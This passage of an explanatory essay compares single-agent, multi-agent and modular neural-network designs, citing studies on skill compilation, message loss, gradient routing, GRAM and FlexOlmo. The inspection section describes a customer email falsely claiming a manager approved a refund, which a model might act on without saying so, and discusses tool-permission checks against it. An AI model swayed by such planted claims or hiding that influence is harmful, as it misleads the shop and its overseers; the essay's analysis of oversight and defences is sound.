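Li measured the saving by rewriting each agent's role in three small multi-agent systems as a skill, a step she calls compilation. The original agents and the compiled versions all used GPT-4o-mini.

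| Task | Agents replaced | Accuracy before and after | Tokens before and after | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 3 | 94% → 92% | 1,407 → 616 | 29% |
| Short Python programs | 3 | 100% → 100% | 1,400 → 749 | 59% |
| Questions that combine several facts | 4 | 84% → 88% | 4,359 → 1,816 | 61% |

On average, compilation saved 54% of the tokens and half the time. Li attributes the token saving to the agents no longer having to repeat the task, the instructions and each other's results.

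The results apply to a narrow case. Each compiled version made one call, in which the model wrote a labelled section for every skill in a set order, such as decompose, solve and verify, so the model didn't have to choose a skill or wait for a tool. Li counted every token equally, so the saving in money could be smaller where providers charge less for reused text. The 100% scores for Python mean only that the programs had valid syntax, and their answers may have been wrong.

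Li also lists conditions for compiling a system without changing its behaviour. The agents' exchanges must fit into a sequence, and all the agents must work from the same history and use the same model. Systems whose agents need private information, independent attempts at a problem or opposing aims don't qualify. Li counts a writer and a critic that take turns as compilable. That is reasonable if the critic is meant to see everything the writer saw, but some of the best evidence for using several agents comes from critics that don't see everything.

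### Choosing among many skills

A compiled system with three or four skills is easy to manage, but an agent may have dozens. Li tested how often GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o picked the right skill from artificial libraries of 5 to 200. Both models were right more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time with 200.

For *n* skills, Li fits the results with this curve:

accuracy ≈ α / (1 + (*n*/κ)^γ)

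Here α is the accuracy with few skills, κ is the number of skills at which accuracy falls to half of α, and γ sets how steeply it falls. The full formula also subtracts a penalty for skills that resemble each other. For GPT-4o-mini, α is about 97%, κ is 92 and γ is 1.72. The curve gives an accuracy of 90% for 20 skills, 72% for 50 and 20% for 200.

The curve is smooth, and measured accuracy fell steadily once there were more than 30 skills, although Li calls this a phase transition. Her suggested limit of 50 to 100 skills is also too high, because at 50 the agent would already choose the wrong skill more than a quarter of the time.

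Similar descriptions caused many of the errors. With 20 clearly different skills, both models were always right. When Li replaced these with ten pairs of similar skills, such as one that adds numbers and one that averages them, accuracy fell by 18–30%. The shop might have the same problem with "cancel an order" and "refund an order". Longer instructions for each skill made no clear difference.

Grouping the skills, so that the model first chose a group and then a skill within it, raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy in large libraries from about 45% to about 84%, and GPT-4o's from 63% to 72%. However, some groups in this test contained near-synonyms, such as "Calculate Sum" and "Compute Total", and only one counted as correct, so some of the errors that grouping prevented would have been harmless.

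The exact numbers may not carry over to newer models or real skills, but *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) describes the problem as still open. It adds that an agent must find skills that work together, and that developers lack a general way to keep the index up to date as skills change. In ordinary software, adding a module doesn't misdirect calls to the existing ones.

### Anthropic's research system

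Some tasks need more text than fits comfortably in one context window. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system for such tasks, in which a lead agent plans a search and creates subagents, each with its own context window. The subagents search in parallel and send their findings to the lead agent, which combines them.

A lead agent running Claude Opus 4 with subagents running Claude Sonnet 4 scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's internal test. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system divided the companies among subagents and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

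This comparison doesn't separate the benefit of dividing the work from the benefit of doing more of it. According to Anthropic, a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so dividing the work roughly quadruples the cost. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic says that several agents work mainly because they help use enough tokens. Still, a single agent couldn't simply have used four times as many, because the system cut off its context window at 200,000 tokens.

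The engineers had to write better interfaces between the agents. At first, the lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent investigated the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Now each subagent gets an objective, a format for its answer, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of its task.

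Agents may be in the middle of a task when a new version comes out, so Anthropic keeps the old and new versions running at the same time and gradually moves traffic to the new one, much as in an atomic rollout.

Anthropic considers several agents a poor fit for tasks where the agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other, which includes most programming.

### Cognition's case for one writer

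Cognition makes the coding agent Devin. A day before Anthropic's post, Cognition's Yan (2025) argued in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* that developers should avoid dividing work among agents by default. He imagined two subagents building a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One misunderstands its part and makes a background in the style of Super Mario, and the other makes a bird that moves wrongly. A third agent then has to combine them.

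Copying the whole task to both subagents would prevent some misunderstandings, but the bird and the background could still end up in different styles because neither subagent sees what the other is doing. Yan argued that every action contains unstated decisions. In Parnas's terms, the visual style is a decision that both parts depend on but that appears in neither interface. Yan preferred a single agent working through the task in order, with a second model to summarise its history if the context window filled up, though he warned that good summaries are hard to produce.

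Ten months later, Yan (2026) reported in *Multi-Agents* that dividing work among agents did succeed when one agent makes all the changes and others only advise or review. Cognition's reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs in each pull request Devin writes, and about 58% of those bugs are severe.

Unexpectedly, the reviewer worked best when it hadn't seen the coding agent's context. Yan suggests this is partly because models make worse decisions as their context windows fill up, and the reviewer starts with an almost empty one. He also suggests that the reviewer can question unsafe user instructions that the coding agent followed. Cognition sells both agents, and Yan gives no comparable figure for a reviewer that shares the context, so the size of the advantage is unknown. But if he is right, merging the coder and reviewer into one agent would remove the reason for having a reviewer.

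Cognition has also started letting a managing agent divide larger jobs among several Devins. The managing agents tended to assume that the other agents had the same context they did. Developers make the same mistake when they expect a remote procedure to change the caller's copy of a basket.

### One agent and several with equal budgets

Anthropic and Cognition both describe their own products. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made a more controlled comparison at Google and MIT. They tested nine models on six kinds of task, in 260 combinations, with the same tools and prompts and matched token budgets. Besides a single agent, they tried four arrangements:

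- Independent agents, whose answers the system joined without checking.
- A lead agent directing the others.
- Agents that debated with each other.
- A lead agent combined with some direct exchanges between the others.

The table shows a single agent's average success rate and the relative change from that rate under the worst and best of the four arrangements.

| Task | One agent | Change with several agents |
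|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

The average change was −0.3%, but the spread matters more. In financial analysis, one agent could read the news while another read company filings and a third studied operations. In Minecraft, each step depended on the one before. A single agent making a wall looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted it. With several agents, one researched the recipe and another checked the inventory, although any agent could see both at once. Only the third agent did useful work.

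Because the token budgets were matched, this comparison tests only the effect of dividing the work among agents. Matching also put several agents at a disadvantage in practice, since they had to share an average of 4,800 tokens per trial and used some of those on messages. Anthropic's system could use far more tokens, so the two results are compatible. Both favour several agents for research that splits into independent parts.

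Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than 45% of the time. They call this their most robust finding, but the support is mixed. Under their strictest checks, it remained clear that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easier for several, but it became uncertain whether extra agents do harm on easy tasks. The rule fit 15 of 16 combinations of model and task in software repair and command-line work, though each result came from only 20 tasks. Office tasks were an exception, where debating agents did slightly better than a single agent that already succeeded 63% of the time.

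Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, but this figure is an estimate of extra work in the records of each run. Measured by failed tasks, errors increased only about 1.1 to 1.3 times across arrangements.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that when agents built applications together, tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents. However, the total number of tokens, which is what a company pays for, kept rising as agents were added.

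### What a message leaves out

A message between agents usually contains less than the sender had read. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use a result from information theory to show why this can matter. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single agent can read, and *M* a message that another agent has written from *C*. Then

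*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. The reason is simple. Whoever has *C* could write the same message and then answer from it in the same way as the receiver. The best possible answer from *C* is therefore at least as good as the best possible answer from *M*.

Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that require linking several facts, giving each arrangement the same number of reasoning tokens. A single agent was best, or statistically tied for best, at every budget except the smallest. With 500 tokens, it answered 39.0% of questions correctly on average, against 38.0% for the best multi-agent arrangement. With 100 tokens, too few for any useful reasoning, several agents did better.

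The argument assumes that a model makes perfect use of everything in its context window. That assumption often fails outside such tests because models can miss details in long texts. A shorter message may then be more useful than the full context. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and adds that stronger models gain less from shorter messages because they cope better with the extra text.

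The argument also assumes that all the information is in *C* from the start. Anthropic's subagents find pages that the lead agent has not seen, so their messages can contain information that is new to it.

What gets lost depends on the kind of message. *What Should Agents Say?* (2026) compares four kinds and finds none that is best everywhere. In the shop, the agent that picks out the facts might send any of these to the agent that decides what to offer:

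| Message | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Everything it wrote | Three pages of notes | The receiver has to read all of it, and so does every later agent |
| A shortened version | "Mug arrived broken, two in stock" | It may omit that the customer is moving house on Friday |
| Only the conclusion | "Send a replacement" | The receiver can't tell what the conclusion depends on |
| Only the finished work | A completed replacement form | The receiver has to guess what to do with it and what evidence supports it |

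The paper recommends treating a message as an update to information that all the agents share, with just enough detail for the next agent to act. Anthropic has a related remedy for results that pass through several agents, in which a subagent saves its work in a file and sends only a reference to it, so no other agent has to retell the contents. The file is like a basket that both modules can reach. It has the same drawback as a shared database, because agents with separate context windows can affect each other through it.

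### What an inspector can read and a program can enforce

A single agent's separate skills may not be inspectable modules, because the boundary around a skill inside one context window is usually only declared, not enforced. The shop can instruct the billing skill to consider only the order and the shop's rules, but the rest of the window is still there. If the customer's email contains the sentence "Your manager has already approved a full refund," the model can take it into account when deciding on the refund, and it may not mention having done so.

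If Billing is an agent with its own context window, the program can send it only the order and the fact that the mug was broken. An inspector can then read what Billing received and confirm that it didn't include the email. But if the agent that reads the email repeats the claim about the manager in its message to Billing, Billing still receives the claim, and the separate windows only let an inspector see where it was passed on.

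| | One agent, one call | One agent, several calls with tools | Several agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| An inspector can read | The brief and the labelled sections | Also which skills the agent loaded, and every tool request and result | Also each message, and the text each agent had in its window |
| An inspector can't tell from the text | Which parts of the window influenced each section | Which parts of the window influenced each step | Which parts of an agent's own window influenced its answer |
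| A program can enforce | The form of the final answer | Which tools work at each step | Which tools each agent has and which text it receives |

Labelled sections are weaker evidence than they appear. A section headed "verify" shows that the model wrote a verification, but the model's answer may have been fixed before then. Messages between agents are more informative in one respect, because the receiving agent has only the message to work from. However, there is also more to read. In the study by Kim and colleagues, a single agent took about 7 turns per task, while a lead agent and its helpers took almost 28. Anthropic had to record every step of its system before it could find out why agents missed obvious information.

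Tool permissions are easier to enforce than limits on what influences a model. An ordinary program carries out each tool request, so it can refuse one regardless of what led the model to make it. The shop's program could accept `charge` only while the billing skill is active. That wouldn't help much if the agent can activate the skill itself, because an email that leads it to take a payment may also lead it to load the billing skill first. The program could instead require a staff member to approve switching skills.

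With several agents, the one that reads emails doesn't need access to `charge`. It can still ask Billing to take a payment, so `charge` should check the request against the order rather than rely on Billing's judgment. All of these checks work inside one process. A service in Drexler's sense could therefore share a process with other services, as long as the surrounding program gives it its own context window, tools and budget.

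Developers could also test a skill in isolation by running it on many cases in a fresh window with only its declared inputs, then comparing the results with those from the shared window. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, they would need to repeat each case. A clear difference would mean the skill had been using something undeclared. They could also leave the skill in the shared window and change a sentence it should ignore, such as the one about the manager, to see whether the refund changes. Li compared only the final answers of whole systems, so her results can't show whether any skill kept to its declared inputs.

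## Separable parts inside one neural network

Skills and agents divide the text that a language model works from, but they may all run on the same trained model, whose internals nobody wrote. For that model to have modules of its own, it would need parts that developers can identify and remove without breaking the rest, each affecting only certain abilities.

### The state that every layer shares

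A neural network computes with numbers called weights, which start out random and are adjusted during training. Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which reads the list, calculates something and adds the result to it. This list is called the residual stream. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the transformer's central communication channel. It resembles the tables that all the modules shared in Parnas's flowchart design, since any layer can read whatever earlier layers wrote there, with no interface to limit it.

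Each layer has two main parts. Attention copies information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each token's list of numbers separately. Most attempts to create modules divide up the MLPs.

During training, the model predicts the next token of a text, and a number called the loss measures how wrong the prediction was. The gradient gives, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. A training program uses the gradient to adjust all the weights slightly to lower the loss. A sentence about card payments can therefore change any weight in the model, as if adding any feature to the shop required small edits to every file.

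### Experts that don't match subjects

Many large models already look modular because they use a mixture-of-experts design. In each layer, a set of smaller networks, the experts, replaces the single MLP. A router scores the experts for each token, and only those with the highest scores run. The layer's output is

*y* = Σ *gᵢ*(*x*) *Eᵢ*(*x*),

where *x* is the token's list of numbers, *Eᵢ*(*x*) is the output of expert *i*, and *gᵢ*(*x*) is the share that the router gives it, which is zero for experts that don't run.

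Suppose a layer has four experts and uses two per token. For the token "refund", the router gives them shares of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. It keeps the top two and, in some designs, rescales their shares to add up to 1, which makes them 0.625 and 0.375. If expert 1 outputs (4, 0) and expert 2 outputs (0, 8), then

*y* = 0.625 × (4, 0) + 0.375 × (0, 8) = (2.5, 3).

If the developers delete expert 2, expert 3 takes its place, and the rescaled shares are about 0.77 and 0.23. If expert 3 outputs (4, −4), *y* becomes roughly (4, −0.9). When developers delete the shop's Stock module, the next call to it fails with an error, but deleting an expert only changes some numbers, so they have to test the model to find out what it has lost.

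A mixture-of-experts model saves computation because it can have many weights but use only a small share of them for each token. Even idle experts take up memory, so companies often spread them over several chips, and tokens travel between chips in every layer. This separates the experts physically, but whether they are also logically separate depends on what they have learned, and ordinary training doesn't require an expert to match any subject that people would recognise.

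The evidence suggests that experts in a standard mixture-of-experts model mostly don't specialize by subject. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained such a model with 128 experts per layer and grouped tokens by which experts the router chose for them. The groups were categories such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. They then kept only the experts used most for a given subject. With a quarter of the experts left, accuracy on questions about that subject fell by about 10 percentage points, and with an eighth left it fell by about 15.

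*The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) reports that three other models relied on much the same experts whatever the subject. The average overlap between subjects was about 0.87, where 1 would mean identical sets of experts. *RouterInterp* (2026) also found evidence that experts do not match the broad divisions of a standard text collection. It proposes instead that each expert covers a mix of small, unrelated topics.

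*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) found clearer specialization by subject. For each subject, it identified the experts that contained an unusually large share of the neurons important to that subject. Those experts received a share of the subject's tokens that was 4 to 26 percentage points higher than their share of other subjects' tokens. This is compatible with the other findings if experts specialize only partly. The results also depend on how specialization is measured. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) proposes examining both the tokens an expert receives and the words its output makes more likely, since an expert could receive mostly mathematical text and contribute only to its punctuation.

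Wang and colleagues got much more usable groups of experts by changing how the model trains:

1. For each document, the router averages its shares over all the tokens.
2. The experts with the highest averages form the document's pool.
3. Every token in the document must use experts from that pool.
4. The size of the pool varies at random from document to document, so the model learns to work with groups of different sizes.

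The method relies on most documents sticking to one subject, so nobody has to label them. In the resulting model, called EMO, groups of tokens corresponded to topics such as health or US politics. Keeping only a quarter of the experts reduced accuracy by about 1 point, and keeping only an eighth reduced it by about 3 points.

The complete EMO model scored slightly lower than the standard one on four of five groups of tests, and about one point lower on average, so its structure may slightly reduce performance, though Wang and colleagues say the two models match. They also suggest switching off certain experts, such as those for gambling or adult content in an app for children. Their main test kept a subject's experts and discarded the others. It shows that those experts are enough for the subject, but not that removing them would remove the model's knowledge of it.

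### Controlling which weights an example can change

Developers can also create a boundary by deciding in advance where the model will store what it learns from certain texts. For example, a tiny network might make a prediction by adding two weights, a core weight of 1 and a billing weight of 0, when the correct answer for a billing example is 3. Ordinary training might raise both weights by 1, which makes the prediction right. If the developers then delete the billing weight, the network still predicts 2, because half of what it learned went into the core weight. If they instead block changes to the core weight during training, the billing weight rises to 2, and deleting it returns the prediction to its original value of 1.

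Cloud and colleagues call this gradient routing. The network makes its prediction with all its parts, as usual. A mask then multiplies the gradient by 1 where an example may change the network and by 0 where it may not. (Values in between are also possible.)

In their largest test, they trained a model with 0.7 billion weights and directed what it learned from 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. They then switched off (ablated) those neurons, repaired the model with a little training on general text, and tried to restore its knowledge of virology by training it on two relevant documents.

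| | Rise in loss after ablation | Rise in loss after repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Virology texts | 1.69 | 0.18 |
| General web text | 1.94 | 0.03 |

At first, ablation harmed performance on general text even more than on virology, so the neurons clearly had other functions too. After the repair and retraining, performance on virology was harmed more, but the difference was modest. The 0.18 rise in virology loss means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability about 17% lower than before, compared with about 3% lower for general text.

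The boundary also covered text beyond the 20 chosen tokens. Virology loss still rose by 0.17 when Cloud and colleagues left those tokens out of the measurement. They call this absorption. Once part of a network contains features that help with a topic, the network also uses them for related text that nobody labelled. This reduces its errors on that text, which weakens the gradient that would otherwise create the same features elsewhere.

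Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used a stricter rule to remove biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology, and treated three kinds of text differently:

| Text | Weights the model uses | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Only the reserved ones |
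| Labelled as another subject | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

Because the model sometimes trains on other subjects with the reserved weights switched off, it learns to work without them. Ablation then did far less harm than in the virology test. The finished model was about as good at general text as an ordinary model trained with 5% less computation. In medicine, chemistry and environmental science, it was worse than a model trained on everything except biology articles, but better than a model whose training data left out those subjects as well.

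The removed knowledge was hard to restore. Retraining the model to predict biology as well as an ordinary model took 350 steps and 92 million tokens of biology, about two-thirds as much biology as the original training data contained. A model that had never seen biology or the related subjects also needed 350 steps. A model treated with RMU, a method that tries to suppress knowledge after training, needed only 50.

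Shilov and colleagues also measured how much knowledge leaked past the boundary when labels were missing. They trained a model on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the language to remove, and left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After ablation, the model's Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Leakage was lower in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million weights. Shilov and colleagues expect that users could get around the removal by pasting the missing information into the prompt, as they can with models never trained on it.

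### Modules that a provider can switch on

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into GRAM, a system with several removable modules. Each layer has a large core MLP, which always runs, and one small extra MLP for each restricted subject. In their main test, these subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code.

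When the model trains on a virology text, the core and the virology module both run. Training always updates the module, but it updates the core and the other shared weights only half the time. On general text, training always updates the shared weights, and one time in five it also runs and updates a random module. This helps the core work equally well with or without modules. In Parnas's terms, the core is at level 0 and the modules are at level 1, since they depend on the core but the core shouldn't depend on them.

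A provider could use one copy of such a model to give a vaccine laboratory access to virology knowledge and withhold it from everyone else. Achieving this usually requires training a separate model for each kind of user, with the restricted texts left out of the training data. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with five such models. GRAM used a fifth as much training computation and closely matched them on general text, on the subjects it was meant to keep and on those it was meant to lack. Its modules added at most 10% to the MLP weights in use. They also worked together, so four modules gave 16 possible combinations.

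The researchers tested whether the missing subjects were really gone by retraining each model on about half a million tokens of restricted text. GRAM resisted this retraining about as well as the models that had never been trained on the subject. A method that suppressed the subject after training lost most of its effect.

A model without virology can still predict virology texts to some extent, because it knows English and some general science. Roland and colleagues measure this with a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 on virology texts would mean that the model predicts them as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. In a test where they labelled only half the training texts, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects. Leaving out the labelled texts gave a score of 0.85, because the unlabelled half still taught the model those subjects. Absorption probably explains GRAM's lower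 score, although Roland and colleagues say this needs direct testing.

The models ranged from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and larger models fell further behind an ordinary model of the same size on the removed subjects. This is encouraging for the method, but the two largest sizes had only one model of each kind, and 5 billion weights is still small for a language model. The experiments also measured only how well the models predicted text, which may not fully reflect what someone could do with them.

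### Experts trained by different owners

GRAM's design allows restricted texts to change the core, so the core is not fully separate. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by training each expert separately. It is intended for organisations, such as hospitals or publishers, that might contribute to a shared model but can't hand over their data.

1. The developers train a public model on data that anyone may use.
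2. Each data owner builds a two-expert model from it. One expert is a frozen copy of the public model's MLPs, and the other starts as the same copy but learns from the owner's data. Attention also stays frozen.
3. The owner trains a row of router weights along with the new expert, so that the router learns when to use it.
4. The developers combine the public expert, all the owners' experts and their router rows into one model.

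A data owner who wants to withdraw can have the expert trained on their data deleted, along with its router row. No other expert has learned from that data, so the boundary between experts comes from the training method and doesn't depend on a measurement. When Shi and colleagues removed the expert trained on news, the model got worse at writing news and changed little on other tasks.

Removing data doesn't always remove the ability it supports, however. The public model never saw the news collection but scored 76.0 on news writing, against 80.7 for the complete model, so most of that ability would remain. The gap was much larger in mathematics, where the public model scored 8.2 and the complete model 48.5. Anyone could also train the reduced model on similar texts from elsewhere. It should learn from them about as quickly as a model that had never seen the owner's data, since the two are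 essentially the same.

In a test with four experts, FlexOlmo scored 47.8 on average, compared with 36.9 for the public model alone. A mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data together scored slightly lower (46.3) with the same amount of computation and moderately higher (51.5) with twice as much. When owners trained their experts without the frozen public expert, the combined model scored only 38.8, because the experts had become too different to work together. The frozen expert gave them a common interface that all the owners trained against and none could change.

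An expert can leak some of its training data while it is in use, even if the data's owner never shares the data itself. Shi and colleagues gave the models the opening words of 10,000 mathematical documents and counted how many documents the models could reproduce almost exactly. The public model reproduced 0.1%, the complete FlexOlmo 0.7%, and a model trained directly on the mathematics data 1.6%.

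### Looking for parts that nobody assigned

Masks and separate experts require developers to decide in advance what each module should learn. Some researchers instead let the model form its own parts and then try to find them.

In the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made this easier by forcing most weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the model. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained, so each neuron had few connections. They then searched for the smallest circuit (a set of connected neurons and channels) that could do each of 20 simple Python tasks. To test a circuit, they froze each neuron and channel outside it at its average value.

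One task was to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first MLP, one neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another distinguishes double from single. An attention head later uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where the model predicts the closing mark. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

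Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss. They were also necessary, since a model did much worse on the task when the researchers disabled its circuit and left the rest intact. But these circuits aren't fully separate modules. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses only 9. In harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several neurons that also did other jobs.

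Understanding a circuit can reveal faults that ordinary tests might miss. One circuit determines how to close a list within a list by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text. The researchers realised that a very long list would dilute this average. When given such lists, the complete model made mistakes, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same ones.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of equal ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the best models, and have instead begun to train sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with "bridges" that translate between their internal states. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in a sparse model and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. A second test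 had a weaker effect. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many individual nonzero weights in sparse models have an understandable role, which isn't true of ordinary models.

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of its own model Claude. The study describes a set of internal representations, called the J-space, which contains what the model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does. According to Anthropic, once "France" is active there, the model can recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still conversed normally but lost what Anthropic calls its "higher-order cognitive functions".

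The name "global workspace" comes from a theory in neuroscience. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary on the study, note that the J-space occupies a band of the model's middle layers. Researchers can therefore identify it, and they can switch it off, but its influence is broad. It is more like Shopify's `Shop` class, which almost everything used, than like a billing module.

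That makes the J-space more useful for inspection than for removal. An inspector could use it to find an intermediate step that the model never wrote down, such as a customer's false claim that a manager had approved a refund. But much of the model's work, including grammar and the recall of simple facts, doesn't involve the J-space, so an inspector who found no trace of the claim there couldn't conclude that it had no effect.

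### Why training tends to produce shared parts

Sceptics argue that there is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce any of this structure. The loss measures only how well the model predicts, so gradient descent will strengthen any connection that lowers it, including connections across the boundaries developers intended. A feature that helps with both billing and medicine, for example, can end up shared between the two modules.

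Experiments support part of this argument. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022) tested networks with built-in modules on artificial tasks that followed several rules. Networks performed well when each rule was assigned its own module from the start. Networks that had to learn this assignment often used only some of their modules and failed to match them to the rules. The problem grew with the number of rules, even though good specialisation would have helped most when there were many.

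*Modular Networks* (2018) discusses a common explanation for how a network can lose its separate modules. A module that happens to do slightly better at first gets more examples, which improve it further, until the others are hardly used. The networks in that study fitted the data worse when this happened, so the loss of separate modules isn't always a sign that sharing works better. Sometimes training gets stuck in a poor arrangement that a better training method can avoid.

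The shared residual stream is an obstacle that is harder to overcome. *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (2024) analysed simplified networks and concluded that a module fails to specialise if it receives any information from outside its own part of the task. In a transformer, every MLP reads the residual stream, to which all the earlier layers have contributed, so by that standard no MLP could specialise perfectly. Gradient routing partly avoids this problem by controlling which training data changes a module. It does not restrict what the module can read, which may be why it produces strong tendencies to specialise rather than perfect boundaries.

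Even a common training technique can work against modules. Training normally penalizes a mixture-of-experts model for using some experts much more than others. Wang and colleagues found that calculating this penalty over only a few documents at a time pushed each document's tokens towards many experts, the opposite of what they wanted. They had to calculate it over a much larger set of documents.

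Changing the training objective can help a network form specialised parts. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) adds terms to the loss that make modules compete, and reports that the modules specialised with no reduction in accuracy. However, the experiments were small and controlled, and didn't produce complete circuits spanning a whole network. Roland and colleagues cite another attempt, which rewarded a network for dividing into clusters. The circuits became smaller, but the clusters didn't become more specialised.

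The sceptics are right about training for performance alone, but GRAM and FlexOlmo show that developers can preserve a boundary by enforcing it throughout training. No method can separate abilities that depend on the same knowledge. Cloud and colleagues point out that much of what someone would need to build a biological weapon is ordinary biology. Shopify could move its billing settings class to the base of the dependency graph when other code needed it, but putting dangerous knowledge in a model's core would defeat the purpose of separating it.

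### An isolation test for a network

To test a part of a neural network in isolation, developers need to check that the part works with only the shared core present, and that taking it out removes only its own ability.

*Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) describes how to run both checks on a trained network. Researchers freeze the weights and search for the smallest set that can still do one task. Then they remove that set and keep the rest. If the task has its own module, the remaining weights should fail at it but still do everything else. Retraining adds a stricter check, because an ability that returns after a few examples was probably still in the network.

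| Method | The part with only its dependencies | The model without the part | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard mixture of experts | Fails: accuracy drops about 10 points with a quarter of the experts | No group of experts clearly corresponds to a subject | None, since the design exists to save computation |
| EMO | Passes: accuracy drops about 1 point | Proposed as a way to restrict abilities | About 1 point on general tests |
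| Shilov and colleagues' masks | The reserved weights need the whole model | Passes, and biology is slow to return | About 5% of training computation |
| GRAM | Passes | Passes, and resists brief retraining | Up to 10% more MLP weights in use, and reliable labels for at least some of the data |
| FlexOlmo | Passes, since each expert trains with only the public model | Passes for the owner's data, though related abilities may remain | 3.7 points, compared with joint training on all the data with twice the computation |
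| Sparse weights | Passes for simple tasks | The task fails, but some of its neurons also serve others | 100 to 1,000 times the computation |
| J-space | Not a separate ability | Many abilities fail together | None, since the researchers study an existing model |

GRAM comes closest to a modular monolith. Its modules run inside one model, a provider can switch them on and off, and both checks give good results with little downside. FlexOlmo's guarantee is firmer, but it covers training data rather than abilities. Developers have to choose GRAM before training begins. FlexOlmo can add experts to an existing model, as Shi and colleagues did with one trained on 4 trillion tokens. However, this doesn't divide what the model had already learned.

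After a language model has learned from large amounts of text, developers usually train it further, for example to make it follow instructions. Roland and colleagues don't know whether this further training would strengthen GRAM's boundaries or weaken them. A provider would therefore have to repeat the removal and retraining tests after each later stage, much as Shopify reruns its isolation test on every change.
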